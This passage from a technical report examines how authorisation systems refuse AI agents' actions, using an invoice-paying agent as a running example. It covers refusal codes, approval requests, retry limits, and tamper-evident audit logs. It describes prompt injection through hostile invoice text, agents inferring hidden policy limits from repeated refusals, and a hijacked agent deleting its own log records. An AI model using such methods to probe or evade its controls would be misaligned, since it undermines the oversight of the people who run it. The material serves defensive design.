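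Even these codes do not always identify the kind of attack. The 40 cases cover eight kinds of attack, with five cases each, but produce only six codes. `RELATIONAL_ENVELOPE_VIOLATION` accounts for 15 cases, so it presumably covers three kinds. If a fault made the system mistake one of those three for another, the score would not change.

The phase matters because a late refusal can leave resources behind. In a further test, an agent's request could cause the system to create and start a container, an isolated environment for running software. The system refused a call to an unregistered tool before creating the container. When an epoch changed later, the system refused the request after creating the container but before starting it. A check that looked only for an unauthorised start would pass both cases, but in the second somebody has to remove the container.

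Overlapping checks can hide the fact that one is missing. When Zheng and Yang removed the rule that authority may not grow from one step to the next, none of their 128 combinations of fault and setting got through, because other checks caught the same requests. This overlap is good for security, but tests would need to check for the rule's particular refusal code, not just the outcome, to detect that the rule was gone.

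### Correct decisions, wrong reasons

Xu and Tan (2026), in *Who May Release, Who Must Repair*, found such a hidden check in their own tests. They study services, such as music recommendation, in which one party computes a result and another decides whether to release it. Each new release needs fresh evidence of permission. One check rejects evidence dated before the previous release. Another rejects evidence recorded before that release, so that nobody can reuse old evidence by changing its date.

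The test ran 144 cases with fresh evidence and 144 with stale evidence on three implementations. All three made the right decision every time. Under the test protocol, the check on recording order was expected to refuse the 144 stale cases, but in every implementation the check on dates refused them first. The order check therefore caused no refusals, and all 144 decisions would still have been correct if it had been broken.

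Xu and Tan then ran another 144 cases with valid dates but the wrong recording order, and all three implementations refused them for the expected reason. Without the predicted codes, there would have been no reason to run this second set. Xu and Tan report agreement on decisions separately from agreement on reasons, which is sensible because implementations can refuse the same case for different reasons.

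The order in which two checks ran made 144 predictions wrong, although nothing insecure had happened. If a company's tests required an exact code everywhere, a harmless reordering could break hundreds of them. It is better to require the exact code where a test targets one particular check, and to accept any denial elsewhere.

### When a code becomes a commitment

Once a company publishes a refusal code, other people's software starts to depend on it. An early version of AADP had separate codes for a daily limit in euros, a monthly limit in euros and a daily limit on actions. The next version replaced them with `budget_exhausted` and `rate_exhausted` and moved the currency and the period into the budget object. The new codes also work for dollars or model tokens, but a gateway written for `cap_eur_day` would not recognise them.

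Moving the detail out of the code helps only if the detail also has a stable form. Saha's specification puts the unit of a budget in a field called `dimension`, while the draft's description of onedoor puts it in `unit`. A gateway that followed the specification might therefore fail to find the currency in an answer from the draft's reference implementation.

Codes named after a situation probably last longer than codes named after a mechanism. `revoked` would still make sense if the company replaced its tokens, fences and queues, while `EFFECT_COMMIT_RACE` would need a new explanation if the system committed effects differently. Engineers still need to know the mechanism when they look for a fault, but it can go in the details.

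New codes are easier to add when a gateway can act safely without recognising them. In AADP, the verdict alone determines whether the gateway may act, so a denial still blocks the action even if the gateway doesn't recognise its code. The gateway must also block the action if it doesn't recognise the verdict. Saha therefore wants the registry to reject a new verdict if an existing one with a new reason code would do.

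AADP's `deny` covers both a revoked permission, for which the agent should stop, and a spent budget, for which it should wait. An agent that doesn't recognise the refusal code cannot tell which to do. The company could add a field with one of four values, `stop`, `wait`, `renew` or `ask`. Other systems would be unaffected, because AADP requires them to ignore fields they don't recognise. The four values would rarely need to change, and the company could later divide `revoked` into finer codes without breaking agents that read only the new field.

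The company should not give a retired code a new meaning. If `expired` meant an expired token this year and an expired approval next year, a search of the log would return both kinds of refusal, and an auditor would have to find out which meaning applied on the day of each one.

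## How much of the reason the agent should see

A precise refusal code helps the accounts agent react correctly, but it also gives information to anyone who controls the agent. For example, an attacker who steers the agent with hostile text in an invoice may learn that only €340 of the day's budget is left. The company therefore has to decide how much of the reason to show the agent.

### Refusals that offer a way to ask

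A finance manager may be willing to approve a large payment, but an agent that receives only "denied" cannot tell that it is worth asking for approval. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a "requestable denial" to the Authorization API for such cases. The OpenID AuthZEN working group adopted the profile in May 2026, but it is still a draft.

A requestable denial is an ordinary refusal with an extra object, `access_request`. The object sets a deadline for requesting approval and can give the address for sending the request. The gateway must still block the action. If the object is missing, the gateway must treat approval as unavailable.

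The profile deals with missing authority rather than missing information. If the decision point only lacks an invoice's cost centre, the gateway can supply it and ask again, but when policy requires the manager's consent, no extra data can replace it.

McGuinness writes that, without such a mechanism, somebody often gets a chat message, clicks "approve" and adds an exception to a list, and nobody looks at the exception again.

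### One payment from refusal to approval

Suppose payments above €5,000 need the manager's approval. At 11:42, before the withdrawal at noon, the accounts agent tries to pay invoice 4425, for €6,200. The decision point's answer could look like this:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-9c41",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "manager_approval",
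      "expires_at": "2026-10-05T11:52:00Z",
      "binding_token": "<signed by the decision point>"
    }
  }
}
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The gateway blocks the payment. It sends the details of the refused action to an approval service, with the signed token from the refusal.
2. The service checks the token's signature and expiry, and compares the request with the refused action. If the amount has changed to €9,000, the service rejects the request.
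3. The service returns a task number. The gateway checks the task's status from time to time or waits for a notification, and it can continue with the same number after a restart.
4. At 11:50 the manager approves the payment. The result contains an approval number and an expiry time, say 12:50.
5. The gateway asks the decision point again and attaches the approval. The decision point confirms that the approval covers this agent, invoice and amount, applies the current policy and answers `true`. The gateway forwards the payment.

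The working group's June draft has this sequence. The details of the later steps come from McGuinness's individual draft of May, which the group can change.

The token ties the approval to one refusal, so nobody can get approval for a small invoice and use it for a large one. The decision point can instead omit the token and let the approval service look up the refusal by its `evaluation_id`. If neither method is available, the decision point must not offer an approval request.

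As in AADP, step 5 requires a fresh decision, so an earlier approval cannot override the manager's withdrawal at noon. If the gateway restarts at 11:51 and does not send another request until 12:01, the decision point returns `false`, although the approval has 49 minutes left. Each approval requires one extra evaluation, which McGuinness considers worthwhile.

By default, an approval covers only the action that the system refused, so an agent that attempts many unusual payments will interrupt the manager often. A company can make approvals broader. McGuinness expects this to reduce refusals and approvals "by orders of magnitude", but offers no measurements. A broad approval also starts to resemble the forgotten exception that the profile is meant to replace, although it expires.

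### Lists of alternatives and missing conditions

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, puts more information in the refusal. The agent declares its goal and reasoning before each action. If the system refuses, it must return a list of the actions the agent may currently take. It can also suggest paths, which are series of steps that would make the refused action available. For invoice 4425, the list might contain `read_invoice` and `flag_invoice`, and a path might begin with attaching a purchase order.

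Sato argues that an agent without such guidance returns to its model with no new information and is likely to fail again for the same reason. The draft's nine refusal codes include `MANDATE_REVOKED`, so an agent can tell a withdrawn permission from one that never covered the action.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by asking for a human decision. Sato requires the system to accept this request if the company has set up escalation and no other request is pending, but in McGuinness's profile the decision point determines which refusals allow a request. McGuinness's approach seems safer after a revocation, because Sato makes no explicit exception for revoked permissions, so the accounts agent could ask the manager at 12:01 to reverse the decision made at 12:00.

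Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to OAuth. When a server refuses a request for lack of authorisation, it returns a 403 status code with an object called `rego_profile`. The object specifies the required permissions, the policy's conditions, whether the user must consent, and which authorisation server can issue a suitable token. The agent uses these details to build a new token request, so its developers do not have to program every server's rules in advance.

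This helps when agents encounter unfamiliar services, but it discloses part of the policy. Liu and colleagues advise servers to include only what the agent needs to make a valid request. That may not hide much, because if the condition is a €50 limit, the agent needs that figure. In their threat model, they trust the agent's ordinary code but not its language model, which suggests another safeguard. A company could have the code build the request from the conditions without passing them to the language model.

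### What a refusal gives away

An HTTP server that does not want to reveal that a forbidden file exists may answer 404 ("Not Found") instead of 403 ("Forbidden"). This works only if the responses for missing and forbidden files are identical, including their length and timing. It can also mislead an honest agent. An accounts agent that gets a 404 for an invoice it is not allowed to open could tell the supplier that the company never received the invoice.

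If a requester can distinguish k different answers, one answer carries at most log₂k bits of information, and n answers carry at most n log₂k. The table compares some designs.

| What the answer contains | Distinguishable answers | Maximum per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or deny | 2 | 1 bit |
| Permit, or a denial with one of four next steps | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One of AADP's twelve reason codes | 12 | 3.6 bits |
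| Any selection from 20 possible actions | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

If a gateway permits 99% of an agent's requests, a plain permit or deny carries at most about 0.08 bits on average. But many answers together can reveal a policy. If a payment limit is a whole number of euros from 1 to 10,000, 14 yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify it, because they can distinguish 16,384 values. An answer that includes the limit reveals it immediately.

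Vague codes slow an attacker down, but they cannot keep a policy secret from an agent that can make unlimited requests. Reducing the distinguishable answers from twelve to five lowers the maximum information an agent can learn per hour by about a third. Allowing 20 requests an hour instead of 1,800 lowers it by a factor of 90. Chinaei (2026) found in *Causality Laundering* that refusals can also leak information through an agent's later actions.

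A sensible rule for the company is that a refusal should disclose only what the agent has permission to read. The accounts agent can already read invoices, so hiding invoice 4425 from it would achieve nothing. If the agent has no right to see the department's budget, the refusal should leave out the €340. McGuinness applies much the same rule to the menus that requesters use to choose a role or permission to request. These menus must leave out anything the requester would not be allowed to request.

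### A coarse code and a reference number

The usual compromise is to give the agent a coarse code and a reference number. The full reason stays in a log, where staff can find it by that number. For invoice 4425, the two versions could be:

```
agent:  denied, next step "ask", reference k7f2-91qd
log:    k7f2-91qd, approval_required, invoice 4425,
        EUR 6200 against a limit of EUR 5000,
        policy version 31
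```

The reference should be random, because a sequential number would reveal how many refusals had occurred between two references, and one built from the policy's name would reveal part of the reason. The `evaluation_id` in McGuinness's profile could serve as the reference, because it already links the refusal to the later approval and the new decision.

The final text of the Authorization API (Gazitt and colleagues) still shows separate reasons for administrators and users, but only as an example. The administrator gets the identifier of the failed policy, while the user gets the message "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". The decision point sends both reasons to the gateway in one response, so the gateway has to remove the administrator's version before it responds to the agent. A mistake in that step would expose the full reason to the agent. The decision point can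 instead send a reference number and withhold the full reason.

Another example in the specification shows how a reason can disclose too much. It gives "resource not found" as the reason for denying access to one document and the subject's role as the reason for another, which would let an agent tell missing documents from forbidden ones.

McGuinness also recommends separating the reasons meant for users from those meant for administrators, and would keep several other fields at the gateway, including the approval number and the addresses for checking or cancelling a request. The accounts agent would see only that its request is waiting for the manager.

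*Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, preprint, 11 August 2026) makes a similar recommendation for the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for official credentials. The preprint is one researcher's audit of how services check those credentials and has no official status. Sokolov defines 17 refusal codes so that others can repeat a check and compare the reasons. Three programs written for the study returned the expected result in all 108 runs.

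Sokolov warns that stable codes can leak implementation details, and therefore proposes coarse public codes with restricted access to the detailed ones. Sokolov argues for this proposal but does not test it, since the 108 runs checked only whether the programs agreed on the detailed codes.

Each of Sokolov's programs checks whether a service is registered before it examines the credential, and reports only the first rule that a request breaks. An unregistered service therefore gets no information about the later checks. The company could similarly begin by checking whether an agent may know about an invoice at all.

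Coarse codes make honest mistakes harder to correct. The company can still identify the faulty field in a `malformed` request, since request formats are rarely secret. For other refusals, it is safer to start with little detail, because the company can add more later but cannot take back what an attacker has learned.

### When an agent may try again

An agent should not resend an identical request soon after most refusal codes, except for faults such as `decision_point_unreachable`. Waiting will not change the answer after `bounds` or `revoked`. After `malformed`, the agent has to correct the request before resending it, and after `budget_exhausted` it should wait for the next budget period.

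Even then, the agent should wait progressively longer between attempts. McGuinness recommends checking on a pending approval every several seconds at first, lengthening the interval to at most a minute, and adding some random variation so that many gateways do not all check at once. If the interval doubles from 4 seconds up to a maximum of 60, a gateway makes 63 checks in an hour, compared with 1,800 at a fixed two seconds. The same schedule would suit retries after a network fault. The gateway should also give a repeated approval request the same identifier, so that the manager receives only one question.

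The system has to enforce these rules itself, because a model may ignore them. Sato has the system count how often it has refused the same action in a session, rather than accept the agent's count. An agent that retries must explain what the system refused, what has changed and why the new attempt should succeed. If the agent does not link the retry to the earlier attempt, the system only logs a warning, though a company's policy can be stricter.

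One of Sato's example policies blocks an action after three refusals. When an agent reaches such a limit, the whole session pauses until a person decides what to do. This ends a retry loop, but a fault or hostile text can then stop the agent's other work too. After three refused payments, for example, the accounts agent could no longer flag an invoice for a person to check. Blocking only payments would do less damage, unless the refusals suggest that somebody has taken over the agent.

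McGuinness recommends rate limits and abuse detection for approval requests and status checks, but gives no figures. The company should also count each agent's refusals across all sessions, actions and gateways. Sato's count covers only one action in one session, so it could miss an agent that is slowly working out the policy.

There is little evidence on what agents do after a refusal. Sato calls the waste from uninformed retries measurable but reports no measurements. E-B28 recorded 31 denied calls, all from a single model, and did not compare bare refusals with detailed ones. A better test would run the same tasks with a bare refusal, a coarse next step and a full reason, and count repeated calls, completed tasks and approval requests for each. It should include agents influenced by hostile text, because a detailed reason might reduce pointless retries by other agents but also make an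 attack easier.

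## Refusals as evidence

The accounts agent gets a coarse refusal code, and the full reason goes into the company's log. This suits the company's own staff, but an outsider can't be sure that the company hasn't changed the log since writing it. Suppose an outside auditor asks in March whether gateway 3 refused a payment on 5 October, half a minute after the manager withdrew the agent's right to pay. Unlike a completed payment, which appears on a bank statement, a refused payment leaves no trace outside the company, so the auditor has only the company's record to go on.

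### A record of one refusal

The auditor needs to know who asked, for what, when, under which policy and revocation, and why the gateway refused. For invoice 4431, for €900, the record could look like this:

```
{
  "record":         "g3-20481",
  "attempt":        "g3-20480",
  "time":           "2026-10-05T12:00:31Z",
  "agent":          "accounts-agent",
  "acting_for":     "finance-manager",
  "action":         "pay_invoice",
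  "request_hash":   "<hash of the exact request>",
  "decision":       "deny",
  "code":           "revoked",
  "policy_version": 31,
  "revocation":     { "delegation": "M-A", "number": 3 },
  "previous_hash":  "<hash of record g3-20480>",
  "signature":      "<made with gateway 3's key>"
}
```

The auditor can use the policy version and revocation number to look up the rules in force at that second. The company can back up the number with a signed revocation statement, and the receipt from gateway 3 shows that the gateway had installed the denial. The last two fields protect the record against changes, and `attempt` helps reveal missing records.

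The record of a refusal must describe the action the system would have carried out, which may differ from what the agent asked for. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), a preprint on containing hijacked coding agents, gives the example of a request to read `config.txt` when that file is only a link to `.env`, which holds the project's passwords. Commey's system works out which file the request would reach and logs that file. Similarly, if the accounts agent asks to pay "the latest invoice" from a supplier, the record should identify the invoice, amount and bank account.

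### Hash chains, signatures and transparency logs

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then:

```
h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ record n )
```

If a forger changes the code in record 20481 from `revoked` to `expired`, the record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 20482. To hide this, the forger must also change record 20482 and every record after it. A program can do that in seconds, so the chain protects old records only if somebody outside the forger's control holds a later hash. For example, the auditor could receive the latest hash every evening. Without an outside copy, the forger could also cut records off the end, and the remaining chain would still be intact.

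A digital signature shows that whoever signed the record had gateway 3's private key. An outsider who gets into the log cannot rebuild the chain without that key. But the company has the key, so it can rewrite the records and sign them again.

A transparency log adds a party outside the company. The log usually arranges its entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, an auditor can check that entry 8 belongs to the tree using three other hashes: those of entry 7, the pair 5 and 6, and entries 1 to 4. The auditor combines these with the hash of entry 8 and checks that the result matches the root. This inclusion proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million entries. A consistency proof shows in a similar way that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

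The IETF published an architecture for such services in June 2026, known as SCITT and written by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. It is a Proposed Standard, so it has been through far more review than the individual drafts that build on it. Registering the refusal would take these steps:

1. Gateway 3 signs the record, which makes it a "signed statement".
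2. The transparency service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must itself publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that the auditor can check offline.

The service may issue the receipt later than step 3, but never before it. The company can also register the same statement with several services, so that no single service can make it disappear.

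Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency makes it possible to hold an issuer to account for lying, but does not stop it from lying. If gateway 3 registers a false record, the record stays in the log with gateway 3's signature. They limit their document to software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components, but others have extended the design to refusals.

| Mechanism | What the auditor can detect | What can still go wrong |
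|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A changed record, if the auditor holds a later hash | The company rebuilds the chain or cuts off its end |
| Signature | A record from anyone without the gateway's key | The gateway, or a thief with its key, signs a false record |
| Transparency log | A change to a registered record, or its removal | The company never registers the record, or the log shows different people different versions |

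### When the log fails

In Commey's system, a gateway that cannot write to its log stops rather than acting without a record. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, which decides whether to allow each request and enforces that decision. The broker writes an authorisation record before it carries out an allowed operation, and a final record with the result afterwards. For a refused request, it writes a single decision record.

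If the broker cannot write the authorisation record, the operation does not run. If the broker cannot write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already taken effect. The log then contains an authorisation without a result. An auditor can see that something may have happened, but has to check the file, or in the company's case the bank account, to find out what.

Blocking every action while the log is down is safe, but requests refused during the outage may leave no record. An auditor could not then tell them from requests that nobody made. Blocking also lets an attacker who can fill the log's disk halt every payment, and Commey puts such attacks outside the scope of the design.

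In Commey's tests on one Mac, signing and adding an audit record took 119 microseconds, out of about 4 milliseconds for a request that did no work. The broker spent most of the remaining time waiting for a separate list, used to catch repeated requests, to reach the disk. It did not wait for audit records to reach the disk, so a power cut could have destroyed the latest ones. Waiting would probably add a few milliseconds to each record. The company should accept that delay because its payments already spend 40 seconds in a queue.

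The agent must also have no access to the log. When Commey removed the agent's sandbox but kept the broker, the agent's process could open the log file and delete records from the end. The broker gives the agent each record's hash and signature as a receipt, which would expose the deletion, but a hijacked agent can't be relied on to keep its receipts. The company should also send copies to the auditor.

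### Counting attempts and outcomes

None of these mechanisms can detect when the company has not written a record. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft last revised on 24 October, is intended to make some of these omissions visible. It covers systems that generate text and images. Kamimura's motivating case is the Grok incident of January 2026. According to the draft, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check that claim.

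The system must write an ATTEMPT record when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. Each ATTEMPT must then get exactly one outcome: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a completed request, or ERROR for a system failure. It follows that:

```
attempts = denials + completions + errors
```

Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts, 30 denials, 965 completions and 4 errors. The outcomes add up to 999, so one attempt has no recorded outcome. The request may still be waiting for a human reviewer, the system may have crashed before it wrote the outcome, or somebody may have removed an outcome that looked bad. The auditor cannot tell which from the count alone, but can find the unmatched attempt and ask about it.

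The auditor has to match each outcome to its attempt by identifier, because equal totals of attempts and outcomes are not enough, for the same reason as with messages between services. Kamimura leaves this check to auditors and advises transparency services not to attempt it.

Someone who deletes an attempt together with its outcome passes both checks. Suppose the missing outcome was a completion, so the totals match at 1,000 = 30 + 966 + 4. If the operator then deletes one embarrassing completion and its attempt, the totals still match at 999 = 30 + 965 + 4. To catch this, an outside party must already hold a commitment to the whole set, such as the root of a transparency log or a signed note that the batch contained 2,000 records. An auditor who has that note and receives 1,998 records knows that two are missing.

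The log cannot reveal requests that never entered it. If a faulty gateway lets some calls through without recording an ATTEMPT, every count and proof will still be correct for the calls that were logged. Kamimura's previous revision stated that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. The October revision is more careful and claims only that an attempt without an outcome becomes detectable, provided the system registered the attempt.

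The company can check its payment log against the bank's. If the bank made 970 payments and the company logged 965 completions, at least five payments lack a completion record. The bank has no record of payments that the authorisation system refused, so this comparison can't reveal refusals missing from the log.

The draft has seen little use so far. Kamimura lists no implementation from outside the author's own organisation. That organisation has a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. No court, regulator or audit has accepted evidence in this form.

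### Adapting the count to tool calls

Kamimura's draft covers refusals to generate content, and it refers readers with agents to a separate draft by Sabey without translating between the two. A company that wants to count tool calls has to write its own mapping, perhaps like this one:

| Kamimura's record | Equivalent for the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | The gateway has received a tool call and has not yet contacted the decision point |
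| DENY | The gateway or payment service has refused the payment |
| GENERATE | The payment has gone out |
| ERROR | A component failed, and the record says whether money may have moved |

A content generation request usually reaches its final outcome at one component, but a payment can pass the gateway and be refused at the fence 40 seconds later. If the gateway records "completed" when it forwards the payment, the refusal becomes a second outcome for the same attempt, and the number of outcomes no longer matches the number of attempts. The company should leave the attempt open until the payment service reports a final result. An auditor should then treat the 20 or so payments in the queue as open attempts, not as missing records.

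A payment that needs the manager's approval could stay open for hours. It is simpler to close the first attempt with a DENY and start a new one when the gateway resubmits the request with the approval. This also follows the rule that an approval requires a fresh decision.

The ERROR category also fits badly. When the gateway cannot reach the decision point, it blocks the payment. This is a refusal in the sense used here, but in Kamimura's scheme a system failure is an ERROR. The company could record such a case as either, as long as it always uses the same one.

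Every record in the draft has an identifier, a time and an issuer. The only other field a DENY record requires is a reference to the attempt. It may also include a reason, as human-readable text. The refusal code, policy version and revocation number would go in extra fields, which the draft permits.

### Staged attacks with signed results

An auditor may also want evidence of how the gateways would respond to an attack that nobody has yet made. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July, defines a "refusal digest" for this purpose. The operator runs each of a published set of attacks, called probes, against a fresh, isolated copy of the system and signs a report of the results.

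For the company, one probe could create a test agent, give it the right to pay, withdraw that right and then try to pay an invoice. The digest contains the exact error message, the system's complete event log for the probe, and the events that must not appear in it:

```
attack:     pay an invoice after withdrawal
outcome:    refused
ground:     "permission revoked"
forbidden:  payment_committed
events:     agent_created, right_granted, right_revoked
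```

The events do not include `payment_committed`, as expected if the gateway refused the payment. The auditor's software verifies the signature on the digest and the hash of every event, confirms that no forbidden event appears, and recounts the refusals instead of trusting the stated total. The digest should also include any attack that succeeded, marked as an unexpected pass. A valid digest can therefore include failures, so the auditor has to check separately that the system refused every attack.

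A dishonest operator could record one good run and present it every week. To prevent this, Sabey uses a different 32-byte seed for each run. The seed determines the names of the test agents and the order of independent steps. An old event log will have the wrong names for a new seed, so the verifier will reject it.

However, the verifier can check this only for probes whose rules it has, and it may not have the rules for a probe the company wrote itself. The operator also chooses the first seed. Sabey recommends deriving each later seed from the previous digest, which links the runs in order, but an operator could still produce a year's worth of linked digests in one afternoon and publish one a week. An auditor who wants proof of a recent run should supply the seed, which is possible because the format doesn't restrict the choice of seed.

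Sabey states two larger limits. The operator attests its own run, so the auditor has only the operator's word for how it ran the probes. The digest also doesn't identify the software build under test, so the company could run the probes on a well-configured copy while gateway 7 runs last year's version. For later versions, Sabey suggests adding a second signature from an independent tester and a fingerprint of the deployed software.

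A missing event also does not prove that no payment was made, because the digest would look the same if the system paid the invoice but failed to record the payment. The test supplier's bank account is better evidence. The verifier requires only that an error message exists, not that it matches the rule under test, so a probe that failed because the decision point was down could count as a refusal.

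### Who signs the record

Every record discussed so far is produced by the company that wants the auditor to accept it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, in which the agent signs each record first and the enforcement service then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature. The agent's signature shows that something with the agent's key made the request, so the gateway cannot invent requests on its own. But both keys may belong to the same company, in which case the agent's signature gives an outsider little extra assurance.

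In *Notarized Agents*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Figuera (2026) assigns the task of recording the outcome to the service that receives the agent's call. The agent's token contains its owner's public encryption key. After carrying out or refusing the call, the service writes a receipt with the status "success", "error" or "denied", encrypts it with the owner's key, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the receipt, because neither has the service's signing key.

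This works well for a refusal at the payment service. If an outside firm runs that service and the fence rejects a queued payment, the firm signs "denied". It does not help with invoice 4431, because gateway 3 stopped the call before it reached the payment service. The better a gateway blocks forbidden calls, the fewer refusals the receiving services can confirm.

The receipts can still contradict a false record. Each contains a hash of the request, so a receipt for a successful payment of invoice 4431 at 12:00:33 would show that the payment went out despite gateway 3's record, as long as both components hash the request the same way. A missing receipt proves less, because a log that holds 20 matching receipts might return only ten, each valid. Figuera suggests the owner could download the whole log, use several logs, or require the log to sign a statement that its answer is complete. The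 first version of the protocol does none of these, and it cannot detect a service that colludes with the company.

Figuera also gives a useful rule for stolen signing keys. Suppose a thief copies gateway 3's key and the company revokes it at 12:30. The thief can still sign a record at 13:00 and date it 11:59. The auditor should therefore ignore the date in the record and use the time when the transparency log registered it, which the thief cannot choose. Any record signed with that key and registered from 12:30 onwards is invalid. Forgeries registered before 12:30 would still pass.

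Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a log. The obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. A payment firm has little reason to produce evidence for its customers' auditors unless a contract or a law requires it.

### Approving a refused payment later

At 14:10 the manager learns that invoice 4431 was for urgent repairs and decides that the payment should have gone through. If the manager then changed the old record from "deny" to "permit", the log would falsely show that gateway 3 let through a payment at 12:00:31, and the auditor would not find that payment in the bank statement.

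Racioppi's *Mandato* calls a later approval a ratification. The manager signs a new record that refers to the refusal, and existing log entries stay unchanged. Ratification changes the legal standing of the agent's attempt, an idea Racioppi takes from the civil law on acting for someone else, but it does not pay the invoice. The company still needs a new request and a new decision for that, so the log shows the refusal, the ratification and the later permit, in that order.

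*Mandato* periodically seals its log with a timestamp from an outside authority. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator can drop or rewrite records added since the last seal. The accounts agent makes a request every two seconds, so an hourly seal leaves the records of up to 1,800 requests open to tampering, and a seal every minute leaves up to 30.

### Guessable hashes and growing logs

A hash conceals a request only if nobody can guess it. Someone who knows the format, the supplier and the invoice number has to guess only the amount. There are a million possible amounts up to €10,000 in whole cents, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them in about a second and see which one matches.

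Kamimura warns of this attack and suggests restricting access to the records, limiting the rate of queries and deleting records after a time. Those measures help little once a hash is in a public log. A better defence is to add a long random value to each request before hashing it and to keep that value in a private store. The company can give the auditor the request and its random value to confirm the record, while outsiders cannot test their guesses without the random value. If the company later has to erase personal data, it can destroy the request and the random value, which makes the hash left in the log practically useless.

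Kamimura also forbids storing the original prompt with the record, so that the log does not accumulate harmful material. For invoices, the company should store the request itself securely, because a hash can only confirm a text that somebody still has.

Even when receipts in Figuera's design are encrypted, anyone can see which service signed each one and which ones belong to the same token. From this, they can infer how busy the agent is and when it stopped.

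One agent's records need little storage. One of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes. With two records of that size for every call, an agent that makes a call every two seconds fills about 40 megabytes a day, or 7.4 gigabytes in six months. A fleet of 1,000 gateways with two calls a second each would produce about 161 gigabytes a day. Checking one day of the fleet's records would take a little over two hours at the 44,000 records a second that Commey measured.

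The company could save space by recording only refusals, but it would lose the count of attempts and outcomes. It would do better to keep all the records on its own systems and register one root with the transparency service for each minute's batch. That takes 1,440 entries a day instead of 346 million, and any later change to a batch would still be detectable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help monitor it in use. The article does not mention refusals, signatures, hash chains or transparency logs. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping*, a guide to the article, notes that under the Act, the specific data to log depends on each system's purpose and risk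 assessment. A log without cryptographic protection could therefore comply and still be weak evidence in a dispute.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

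Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Kamimura suggests at least two years for companies with legal logging duties, but according to the draft, following this suggestion does not establish compliance with any law.

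An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, although one that decides who gets credit would be. The finance company is more likely to keep good records because of its auditors, bank and suppliers than because of the Act.

### A recorded refusal can still be wrong

Suppose the company uses a tree cascade at noon, which also cuts off the sub-agent that purchasing still sponsors. At 12:03 a gateway refuses payment on one of purchasing's invoices with the code `revoked`. The refusal record has a valid signature, an unbroken chain, a receipt from a transparency service and a matching attempt, but the gateway should have let the payment through.

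According to Kamimura, a record establishes that somebody claimed a refusal and when, but not that the refusal was correct. A gateway that wrongly refused every payment for a year could still produce a flawless record of each refusal.

To test whether a refusal was correct, the auditor has to repeat the decision, so the company must keep the original request, the policy version, and the delegations and revocations that applied at the time, along with the record. The same inputs must also produce the same decision each time. Racioppi's system keeps language models out of the decision and records the result of each condition it checked, so an auditor can follow the reasoning. If a model had judged whether an invoice looked suspicious, a second run might give a different answer, and the auditor could not tell from comparing them whether the first was right.

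In purchasing's case, repeating the decision with the same revocation list would produce the same mistake, because the list itself was wrong. The auditor would have to work out from the delegations which agents should have lost the right to pay. If the list was right but the manager had misjudged the accounts agent, recalculating would not reveal the error. Somebody who knows the business would have to check whether the company owed the money on a sample of the refused invoices.
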